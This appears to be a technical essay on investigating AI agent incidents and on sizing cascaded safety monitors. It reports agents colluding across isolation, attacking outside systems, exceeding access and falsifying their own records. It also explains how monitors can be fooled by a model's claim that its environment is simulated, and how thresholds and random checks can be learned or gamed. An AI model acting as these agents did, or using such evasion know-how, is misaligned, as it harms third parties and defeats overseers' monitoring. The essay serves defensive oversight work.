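*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, left messages for each other on a shared internal server. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The last meaningful attack took place on 13 July, but OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held the messages by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in a way that matters, but they could not rule it out, as they could have with an earlier copy.

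Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests, in which Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and within a day had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

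At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without stored transcripts, these incidents might have gone undetected. The earliest dated from April, so a 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed the evidence long before the review began in late July.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read someone's personal information.

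SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missed transcripts as a separate batch. If so, the fourth incident was not among the 141,006 runs, and reading them more carefully would not have found it. Investigators can reduce the risk of such an omission by using records kept for another purpose, such as the test schedule, compute bills or network logs, to define the set of transcripts to review. If the network logs show outside connections from a test that has no transcripts in the set, the set is incomplete.

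### The search as a second cascade

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it selected. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

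This search was also a cascade with clean exits. Its escalation rate was 1.9%, about a third of the rate in Anthropic's deployed cascade, and roughly 472 million transcripts exited without a review by Claude. Any incident in those transcripts was an exit miss.

The filter suited the question because an attack on an outside system will usually leave an address in the transcript. An attack might leave no public address there if the log broke off early, if nobody stored a tool's output, or if the agent reached the outside through a server with an internal name. The filter was also not designed to find harm inside the company's own network. OpenAI's agents exchanged their messages through an internal server, and a search for public addresses could miss that kind of cooperation.

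Wijk and colleagues had a related problem. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the known steps of the intrusion. Such a set is useful for studying how an attack worked, but not for estimating how many agents refused to join, because agents that took part are more likely to match the search. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anything. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack grew, more than 90% joined it. An operator who investigates misuse should likewise select transcripts from agents that had the opportunity, such as access to a certain tool, before selecting by signs of harm.

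### Replaying monitors on known incidents

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents if they had been running. One was auto mode, a feature of its coding product Claude Code, in which a classifier examines each action the agent proposes and can deny it. Another was a two-stage offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter. The table gives the share of actions each would have denied or flagged.

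| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | — | Probably a miss |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed this reasoning and left only the user's turns, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

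Always removing the reasoning would not solve the problem, though. The monitor flagged the internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had caused. An investigator should therefore replay such a monitor twice, with the reasoning and without it, and review anything that either run flags. This doubles the compute, but an investigation covers far fewer transcripts than a live monitor.

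The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would presumably have fired on harmless runs of the same exercise too, and Anthropic does not use them in such tests because they flag so much. Anthropic also scored the models' actions alone, which is more informative. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

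Anthropic reports that its newest live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. That should help with similar incidents, but the company built these monitors after the first three incidents came to light. They should be expected to catch those incidents, and doing so is weak evidence of how well they would detect something different.

A replay also doesn't show what the agent would have done after being stopped. When auto mode denied an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one, which auto mode often denied too. Anthropic expects auto mode would broadly have stopped Mythos 5, but ran only a limited number of experiments. The 66% is therefore the share of recorded actions that auto mode would have denied, and doesn't measure how much harm it would have prevented.

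The investigator needs to replay the exchange through the exact versions of the cascade's stages that ran at the time, as well as newer ones. The old versions show which stage failed. A newer first stage may escalate the exchange and a newer second stage may flag it, but neither result explains why the original cascade cleared it.

### Reconstructing the sequence

A chat may take minutes to read, but Anthropic's seven incident runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and one contained more than 2,000 actions. Investigators should establish what the agent did before they explain why, because the agent's own explanation can mislead both investigators and monitors.

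In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's stated beliefs alone. It now attributes the attacks partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

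The new conclusion rests partly on resampling, in which the investigators return a model to a chosen point in the transcript, change one piece of evidence and let it continue, many times. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The table shows how often the resampled model kept interacting with that company's systems, including when it only read public pages.

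| Change to the transcript | Runs that continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Telling Opus 4.7 that the company was real made almost no difference, but telling it that it had no permission did. Clearer evidence that the target was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did either, until the evidence was unambiguous.

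In the third incident, the internal research model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, and in July Anthropic counted this as a reason for optimism. But when Anthropic resampled the model from that point, it backed away in only about 5.5% of runs, so a single transcript may not show what a model usually does.

Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk's team also lacked the times of individual actions, so they estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had also falsified parts of some records, so investigators need a second source that the agents cannot alter.

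Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The researchers used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI in six days. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data in an early version of a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist.

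The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One did not make clear that an agent's deceptive use of stolen credentials was malicious. The offline monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation had a similar weakness. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Wijk and colleagues used for the analysis, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators can reduce these risks by using another developer's model for part of the work and by having people read a random sample of the original transcripts, including some that the analysts considered unremarkable.

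OpenAI's cyber classifiers also interfered with the analysis at first, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then provided access without the classifiers. An operator should prepare such access in advance, because its own monitor may otherwise slow the investigation.

### What outside investigators had and lacked

METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days there because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about their data. They received complete chains of thought, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and, at their request, had their limit on tokens per minute raised tenfold.

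The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They had to request each dataset, and OpenAI ran the searches that produced it. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation covered what the agents did but not which monitor should have stopped them. It did not examine whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere or how the behaviour had arisen in training, although METR had wanted such investigations to answer both questions. METR had set out its questions, and the access they might require, in a post on 28 July 2026.

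Reviewers' access to Anthropic has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report of August 2026, which describes the offline monitor, so they could assess Anthropic's argument but not replay the monitor. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. For the four incidents, METR has a separate agreement, initially for eight weeks, that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

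Outside investigators of a cascade need to choose for themselves which material to examine from what the first stage cleared. They also need the scores for that material and the ability to run each stage. Preparing for an outside investigation can also help. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search because it was assembling transcripts for METR.

### What a search that finds nothing can support

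Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents. If its recall was R and the incidents were independent, the chance of finding all four was R⁴, which is 5% when R is 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. The result therefore rules out a recall below 47% with 95% confidence, but it is still plausible that the search misses half of all incidents.

More known cases would give a stronger result:

| Known cases, all found | Lowest plausible recall |
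|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even 47% may be too high. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the wider search. All four came from tests built by the same partner and involved an open internet connection, which the first-stage filter looked for. If Anthropic designed the filter with these incidents in mind, finding them again shows little more than that the filter worked as intended.

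The absence of new incidents is some evidence that few remain undiscovered. Suppose there were three more in the population, each as easy to find as the four known ones, and that the search found four of the seven. Only one of the 35 possible sets of four consists of exactly the known incidents, so the chance of finding that set would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. With two more incidents, it would be 1 in 15. Three or more undiscovered incidents are therefore unlikely, if they resemble the known ones.

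That condition is the weak point, because the known incidents were ones a search could find. Similar searches, however many were run, could miss an incident that leaves no address in the transcript. The null result is reasonable evidence that few incidents like these four remain among the 481 million transcripts, but very weak evidence about incidents of a different kind.

Even a large random sample of the discarded transcripts could leave many incidents undetected. Suppose Anthropic doubled its second-stage compute so that Claude could review another 9.2 million transcripts, chosen at random from the 472 million discarded. If Claude found nothing, then by the rule of three, the discarded transcripts could still contain up to 3 × 472/9.2, or about 154, incidents.

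Planted cases are more efficient. People who have not seen the filter could write 59 transcripts of varied incidents, some without any obvious address, and add them to the population. If the search found all 59, investigators could be 95% confident that its recall on that mix of incidents was at least 95%. Any it missed would show which stage had failed.

Investigators can also use an independent record to check how complete their evidence is. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, a result of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. The operator of a cascade can run a similar check using harmful exchanges that victims, the police or security companies discovered,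 counting how many of them its own search finds.

A null result also applies only to the population and level of harm that the search covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The count of four does not include these runs.

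Further cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents and found that they had minimal impact. They are consistent with the September result, which excluded only incidents of similar or worse severity, but they show that it did not mean nothing else had happened. An operator who reports a null result should state the population, the filter, the severity threshold and the lowest plausible recall.

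### Correcting the exit rule

Lowering the threshold after an exit miss until that one exchange would have escalated can add a lot of work for the second stage and still miss similar exchanges. Suppose the exchange scored 0.03 and the threshold was 0.10. If a threshold just below 0.03 raised the escalation rate from 5.5% to 20%, the second stage would receive 145,000 more exchanges per million. A similar exchange that scored 0.02 would still exit.

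A narrower rule may work better if the investigation has identified what the first stage missed. For example, the cascade could always escalate a session in which the agent contacts a system outside its assigned task, whatever the probe's score. If the first stage missed the exchange because its input left out relevant information, such as a tool's output, the operator should add that information to the input.

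Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a correction of this kind. A new classifier detects in real time when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Changing the threshold would not have helped with transcripts outside that sample, and the remedy was to monitor more runs.

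Anthropic also found errors at the last step of a different review, which looks for flaws in its training environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An operator should check for the same mistake before blaming the first stage, because a more sensitive filter does not help if reviewers dismiss its correct flags.

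The operator can test a correction in three ways. If it knows of several incidents, it can design the new rule without using one of them, then check whether the rule catches it. It can run the rule on ordinary stored traffic to measure the new escalation rate. It can also replay the clean exits it still has through the corrected cascade, which may reveal other exchanges that got through for the same reason.

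A monitor that also runs during training needs another precaution, because if training penalises the model whenever the monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid the flags without giving up the behaviour. Anthropic modified the version of its new classifier that it uses in training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

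## Dividing compute between the stages

Lowering an exit threshold, auditing clean exits and keeping spare capacity all use compute. An operator with a fixed compute budget has to choose between them, and so needs to know how much compute the cascade already uses and how much harm each option would prevent per extra unit.

### What a cascade costs

For a two-stage cascade,

daily cost = N × (c₁ + q × c₂) + A + S + R,

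where N is the number of exchanges a day, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stage once, and q is the escalation rate. A, S and R are the costs of auditing, storage and spare capacity.

The expression in brackets is the average compute per exchange. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which the stronger model uses 2.7 times as much compute as the weaker one and 20% of items escalate. The cascade then uses an average of 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54 times the weaker model's compute, which is 43% less than running the stronger model on everything. A cascade uses less compute than its second stage alone only if q is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 63% in this example.

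### How a probe changed Anthropic's costs

In Anthropic's first two-stage cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute per exchange was 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage, which was meant to save compute, accounted for 77% of this.

Anthropic then replaced the small language model with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in compute with Gemma 3, a family of open models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe therefore adds almost no compute, and with 5.5% of traffic escalated, average compute falls to 0.055, about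 an eighth of what it was.

The published overheads of the four systems agree with this calculation:

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the first system, not to the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic earlier reported that its original classifiers added 23% to the compute of the model they guarded. If the first system in the table added as much, the production cascade would add about 0.8%.

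Stopping early produced only part of the saving. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer second-stage model alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 from stopping early. The compute equation predicts 2.3, so the rounded figures agree with it only roughly.

The probe also changed where an operator can save the most compute. In the older cascade, ending escalation altogether would have saved only 23% of the compute, so the first stage was the place to economise. In the newer one, the second stage uses nearly all the compute, so total compute is roughly proportional to the escalation rate.

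### Choosing a first stage

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several first stages that use little compute in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained classifiers to recognise prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Some were separate small models, while others reused the guarded model's computations, either through a probe or by retraining a copy of its last layer as a classifier.

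The table gives the compute each method uses as a percentage of the guarded model's compute. The figures for the two probes without a suffix and for the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model.

| Method | Cost | Performance by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
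| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Close to a separate model costing 25% |

The researchers then used each method as the first stage of a cascade whose second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer did best. Either could cut the compute used by the full-size classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

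The better first stage depends on the compute budget. If the budget is 5% of the guarded model's compute, the retrained layer uses 4.25% by itself, so the second stage can run on only 0.75% of traffic. With the probe as the first stage, the second stage can run on 4.9%. In the experiments, the probe was the best first stage at budgets below 5%, while the retrained layer generally did better at larger budgets.

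These results come from a fixed set of about 6,500 harmful prompts, including some jailbreaks written to attack other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if it is easier to fool. An operator should therefore compare first stages under attack before choosing the one that uses the least compute.

Probes now take so little compute that an operator can run many of them. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built classifiers that each combine about four features of a model's activations with three or four logic gates. Running 1,000 of them at once left the model with 97 to 98% of its normal throughput. But every probe also causes escalations. If each of the 1,000 wrongly escalated just one harmless exchange in 10,000, together they could escalate up to 10% of traffic. At a second-stage compute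 of 1, reviewing those escalations would take far more compute than running the probes.

### The rule for dividing a budget

An operator should divide compute so that the last unit given to each use prevents the same amount of harm. Otherwise, moving compute to where it prevents more harm would improve the monitor without increasing total compute.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves a version of this rule for cascades of language models that answer questions. At the best setting, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected cost from further processing is the same at every threshold, except any at its limit, where the cascade escalates everything or nothing. The ratio is calculated for items exactly at the threshold, because a small change in the threshold affects only those items.

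The second stage's average catch rate can therefore mislead an operator who is deciding whether to lower the threshold. In the invented day of traffic, the second stage catches 81 harmful exchanges in 55,000 runs, or one in every 679 runs. Of the 18,900 exchanges that exit just below the threshold, eight are harmful, and the second stage would catch about seven of them, or one in every 2,600 runs. An operator who relied on the average would expect almost four times as many extra catches as lowering the threshold would produce.

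*GLiNER Guard* (2026) contains figures from which an operator could calculate such returns. Its first stage is a small classifier with 147 million parameters, and its second is a safety model with 8 billion. Raising the confidence required for an exit from 0.95 to 0.99 had these effects on a public test set:

| | Share escalated | F1 | Gain per point of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 43% → 62% | 77.4 → 81.1 | 0.19 |
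| Responses | 35% → 58% | 65.0 → 70.2 | 0.23 |

If prompts and responses take the same compute to check and matter equally, moving some escalations from prompts to responses would help only slightly, because the returns from each are already close. These returns would be different in live traffic, because harm is much rarer there than in a test set.

The rule also applies to adding a third stage. Bouchard chose the best cascades from a pool of eight models, using five sets of questions and nine kinds of confidence score. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

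The reason lies in what the confidence scores measure. For two models, Bouchard shows that escalating by score instead of at random improves accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates, by

G(first model) − G(second model), where G = a × (1 − a) × (AUROC − ½).

Here *a* is a model's accuracy, and AUROC measures how well the first model's confidence score separates the questions a given model gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time and the second 85%. If the score has an AUROC of 0.8 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, which means it carries no information about where the second will fail, the gain is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.3 points. If the AUROC for the second model is 0.7, the gain falls to 3.8 points, because many of the escalated questions are hard for both models.

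A monitor can also waste compute in its later stages on exchanges that remain ambiguous at every stage. Pona and colleagues define effective delegation capacity as the share of items on which the second stage improves the score. Escalating more than that share uses compute without improving the verdicts.

### Spending 10,000 more units

This example applies the rule to the invented traffic, assuming that one run of the second stage uses 1 unit of compute and one run of the first stage uses 0.01. A linear probe would use much less than 0.01, but the higher figure allows for a stronger first stage.

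| Use | Units a day |
|---|---|
| First stage, on 1,000,000 exchanges | 10,000 |
| Second stage, on 55,000 escalated exchanges | 55,000 |
| Audit of 1,890 high-scoring exits | 1,890 |
| Audit of 945 other exits | 945 |
| Spare second-stage capacity | 5,000 |
| Total | 72,835 |

The two stages together use 65,000 units of compute, compared with 1,000,000 for running the second stage on everything. The audit adds about 4% to the 65,000, and the spare capacity assumed in the discussion of floods adds about 8%. The table leaves out storage, which needs disks rather than compute, and human reviewers' time.

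Suppose the operator has about 10,000 more units of compute a day. The operator could lower the exit threshold so that the 10,000 highest-scoring exits go to the second stage. Alternatively, the operator could use 18% more compute on each second-stage run, for example by running a larger model, or send 10,000 randomly chosen clean exits to the second stage.

The gains depend on assumptions, all of them invented:

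- Five of the ten daily exit misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring exits.
- The larger model raises the second stage's recall on escalated exchanges from 90% to 93%.
- For exchanges that now exit, the second stage's recall is 90%.

The table compares a normal day with a day during an attack. On the attack day, 40 more harmful exchanges exit with very low scores, which raises the number of exit misses to 50.

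| Use of the 10,000 units | Extra caught, normal day | Extra caught, during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wider escalation | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Better second stage | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Random escalation | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On a normal day, wider escalation is the best choice, raising recall from 81% to 85.5%. The larger model would have to reach a recall of 95% to match it. The same 10,000 units would also be enough to double the first stage's compute, but this would have to halve exit misses to match wider escalation.

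Wider escalation loses its advantage as it extends to more exits. The next 8,900 exits contain three more exit misses, and escalating them would catch 2.7 of them, or 3.0 per 10,000 units. A better second stage would catch about as many, 2.7 per 10,000 units, so at this point the operator could reasonably divide the compute between the two. The other 926,100 exits contain only two exit misses, and escalating them would catch 0.02 per 10,000 units.

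Random escalation would probably reveal the attack within a month, although it looks like a poor choice by this measure. It selects about 1.06% of clean exits, so during the attack it catches only about one harmful exchange every two days, or about 14 a month, compared with three in a normal month. An alarm set to go off at eight catches in a month would detect the attack within a month 97% of the time and would go off in fewer than 1% of normal months. The existing audit reviews so few low-scoring exits that it would find only one or two of the attack's exchanges in a month. Wider escalation and the larger model would not reveal the attack, because none of its exchanges would reach the second stage.

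As in the audit, people would have to check the flagged exchanges. At one false flag per 1,000 harmless exchanges, they would read more than 300 flagged exchanges a month to find the 14 harmful ones.

To compare the options, the operator has to estimate how likely such an attack is. Suppose it would normally last 90 days, but random escalation would let the operator stop it after 30. At 40 harmful exchanges a day, stopping it 60 days early would prevent 2,400 of them. Wider escalation would catch about 405 harmful exchanges over the same 90 days. Random escalation is therefore the better use of all 10,000 units if the chance of such an attack in any 90 days is above about one in six.

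Dividing the units is safer than guessing that probability. During the attack, escalating 5,000 exits at random would still catch about seven harmful exchanges in a month, compared with one or two in a normal month. With an alarm set at five such catches, the operator would detect the attack within a month 84% of the time, and could use the other 5,000 units for wider escalation.

### The case against random escalation

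A standard result in statistics explains why random escalation catches so little on a normal day. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, concerns a choice between two hypotheses, here that an exchange is harmless or that it is harmful. For an exchange with observed features x, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that flags x when the likelihood ratio Λ(x) exceeds a fixed threshold has the highest recall of any test with the same or a lower false positive rate. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, a first stage's false positive rate is almost the same as its escalation rate. The best use of an escalation budget is therefore to escalate the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios.

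Suppose one group of exchanges contains 1% of harmless traffic and 20% of harmful traffic, and another contains 1% of harmless traffic and 2% of harmful traffic. Their likelihood ratios are 20 and 2. Random escalation gives the two groups the same priority, although escalating either uses about the same compute and the first contains ten times as much harmful traffic.

Under the lemma, random selection is useful only when many exchanges have exactly the same likelihood ratio. Escalating all of them may exceed the budget, and escalating none may leave part of it unused, so the test can escalate a random share of them.

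### Randomising between thresholds

Kramár and colleagues use chance in a related way in their study of Gemini. They tested many pairs of thresholds, each with its own compute use and error. When the compute budget falls between the amounts used by two pairs, the cascade can choose one of the two at random for each prompt, with probabilities that make the average compute use equal the budget.

As an invented example, setting X escalates 4% of prompts and has an error of 2.4%. Setting Y escalates 8% and has an error of 2.0%. To escalate 5% on average, the cascade uses X for three-quarters of prompts and Y for the rest:

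escalation rate = 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%

error = 0.75 × 2.4% + 0.25 × 2.0% = 2.3%.

A single setting between X and Y might also escalate 5%. Randomising between X and Y is better only if that setting's error is above 2.3%. On a graph of error against compute, randomising between two settings can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the best available frontier is the lower edge of the tested settings' convex hull.

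Randomising cannot reduce the error below that of the best single setting, because an average of two errors is never lower than both.

Kramár and colleagues also point out that attackers can exploit a random decision by repeating a request until they get the result they want. In the example, a prompt that X clears and Y escalates has a 75% chance of a clean exit on each attempt, so the chance of at least one clean exit in five attempts is 99.9%. A fixed setting of Y would escalate the prompt every time.

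An operator can reduce this risk by computing the choice from a secret key and the account's identity, so that repeated requests from one account get the same setting. Attackers with many accounts could still try again. A monitor that handles a million exchanges a day rarely needs to randomise its threshold, since it can usually match its budget closely by moving the threshold slightly.

Escalating clean exits at random avoids this weakness because it only adds checks to exchanges that would otherwise have had none. Each repetition therefore increases the attacker's risk of being caught. Threshold randomisation, by contrast, sometimes clears a prompt that a stricter setting would have escalated.

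### What inspection games add

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that the distribution of harmful exchanges is fixed, but attackers can change it by learning which exchanges score low. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that extends statistical testing to this situation. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is obeying a rule, and that party takes the inspections into account when deciding whether to break it.

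*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport. Passengers have no reason to pay if inspectors never check, but if inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay and the checks cost more than they are worth. At equilibrium, inspectors check each passenger with probability f/b, where f is the fare and b is the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they check 5% of passengers. Travelling without a ticket then costs an average of 0.05 × €60 = €3, the same as the fare.

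In equilibrium, if a check costs e, a share e/b of passengers travel without paying, so the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In Munich, checks were about as frequent as in the model's equilibrium, but the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. If a monitor's escalations cause a visible delay, attackers get a similar warning.

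For arms control, Avenhaus derives the detection probability needed to deter a violation. If an undetected violation gains the violator d and a detected one costs b, a violation does not pay when

probability of detection > d / (b + d).

If an attacker would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, deterring an attempt requires a detection probability above 50%. In the invented traffic, randomly escalating 10,000 exits detects each exit miss with a probability of only 0.95%. That would deter a single attempt only if the loss from being caught were more than about 104 times the gain from success. Losing an account is rarely that serious, because the attacker can usually open another.

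Repeated attempts raise an attacker's risk of being caught. If each draw is independent, the second stage has a 62% chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful requests that would otherwise exit early, and a 94% chance with 300 requests. Random escalation therefore helps against people who refine an attack through many attempts or use it many times, but does almost nothing to stop someone who needs only one answer.

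The schedule of checks also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a game in which an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The other party sees each inspection and may break the rule in any period. An inspection in the same period catches the violation and ends the game.

Both sides must act unpredictably. If the penalty for a detected violation equals the reward for a successful one, and the inspector has one inspection for ten periods, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/11. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second period, then 1/9, and so on. With two inspections for ten periods, the first-period probability is 10/56, about 18%. These probabilities depend only on the penalty and on how many periods and inspections remain. The inspector doesn't need to know whether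 earlier violations succeeded, so the strategy suits a monitor that cannot detect its own exit misses.

The inspector does better by openly committing to this random schedule. Under von Stengel's assumptions, the other party then obeys the rule while any inspections remain, but nothing prevents a violation after the last one. A monitor with a fixed daily quota of random checks has the same weakness if attackers can tell when it has used them up. Deciding independently whether to check each exchange avoids this, because the chance of a check then stays the same all day. The operator can announce that it escalates some exits at random without revealing how it selects them.

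Deterrence is weaker for monitors than in these games because the second stage misses some harmful exchanges, operators may be unable to identify the person behind an account, and some attackers do not care about being caught. The stronger reason to randomise is that attackers can't be sure of avoiding the second stage, however well they understand the first, so they would have to evade both to be safe.

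### How the best division changes

The value of preventing one harmful exchange determines how far the operator should lower the threshold. The table uses the gains assumed above.

| Use of extra compute | Second-stage runs, or equivalent, per harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|
| Escalate the 10,000 highest-scoring exits | 2,200 |
| Escalate the next 8,900 exits | 3,300 |
| Improve the second stage | 3,700 |
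| Escalate all other exits | 515,000 |

If preventing a harmful exchange is worth 1,000 runs, as it might be for spam, none of these is worthwhile. At 3,000 runs, only the first is. At 10,000, the operator should escalate the top 2% of exits and improve the second stage. The second stage should check everything only if prevention is worth more than 515,000 runs, as it may be for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

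A monitor may need to divide its compute differently for different agents. Avenhaus reports an arms control result that inspectors should concentrate on the areas where violations would be most profitable, and that violations will concentrate there too. So an operator could use a lower threshold and more random checks for agents that can move money than for agents that can only search documents.

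Wider escalation catches less when attackers adapt. If they learn to lower their scores, so that only one of the ten exit misses is still among the 10,000 highest-scoring exits, escalating those exits would catch 0.9 a day instead of 4.5. A better second stage would catch 2.7 more a day, or only 1.5 more if attackers also got half of all harmful exchanges through the first stage. In both cases, the operator should move compute to random escalation, or to a first-stage signal that the attackers haven't learned to control. If nobody is adapting, as when agents make mistakes, the scores remain informative, and a small random audit is enough to check them.

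The last consideration is whether the harm can be undone, because the value of a check depends on how much harm it can still prevent or reverse. Suppose a review a day later lets the operator reverse 80% of the damage, for example by having a fraudulent website taken down. If overnight compute costs half as much as live compute, an offline check averts or reverses 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as much harm per dollar as a live one. The operator should then keep live escalation narrow and run the second stage more widely at night.

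If the harm is irreversible, catching it late does nothing for that exchange. Nobody can take back instructions that a user has copied, or recover a deleted database that had no backup. Compute should then go first to live escalation and to enough spare capacity to keep it running during a flood. Random checks should also run before the user receives the answer, because later checks are useful mainly for finding ongoing attacks.

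Long agent tasks fall between these cases, because the damage may grow while the agent works. Avenhaus analyses inspections in which the loss increases in proportion to the time before detection. Suppose an agent works for ten hours and the operator can run only one check before the final review. If the check always comes after five hours, an agent that knows the schedule can start causing damage just afterwards and have almost five hours before the final review. If the check comes at a random time, the agent can't be sure of avoiding it until it has happened, so the operator should also keep the agent from noticing the check.
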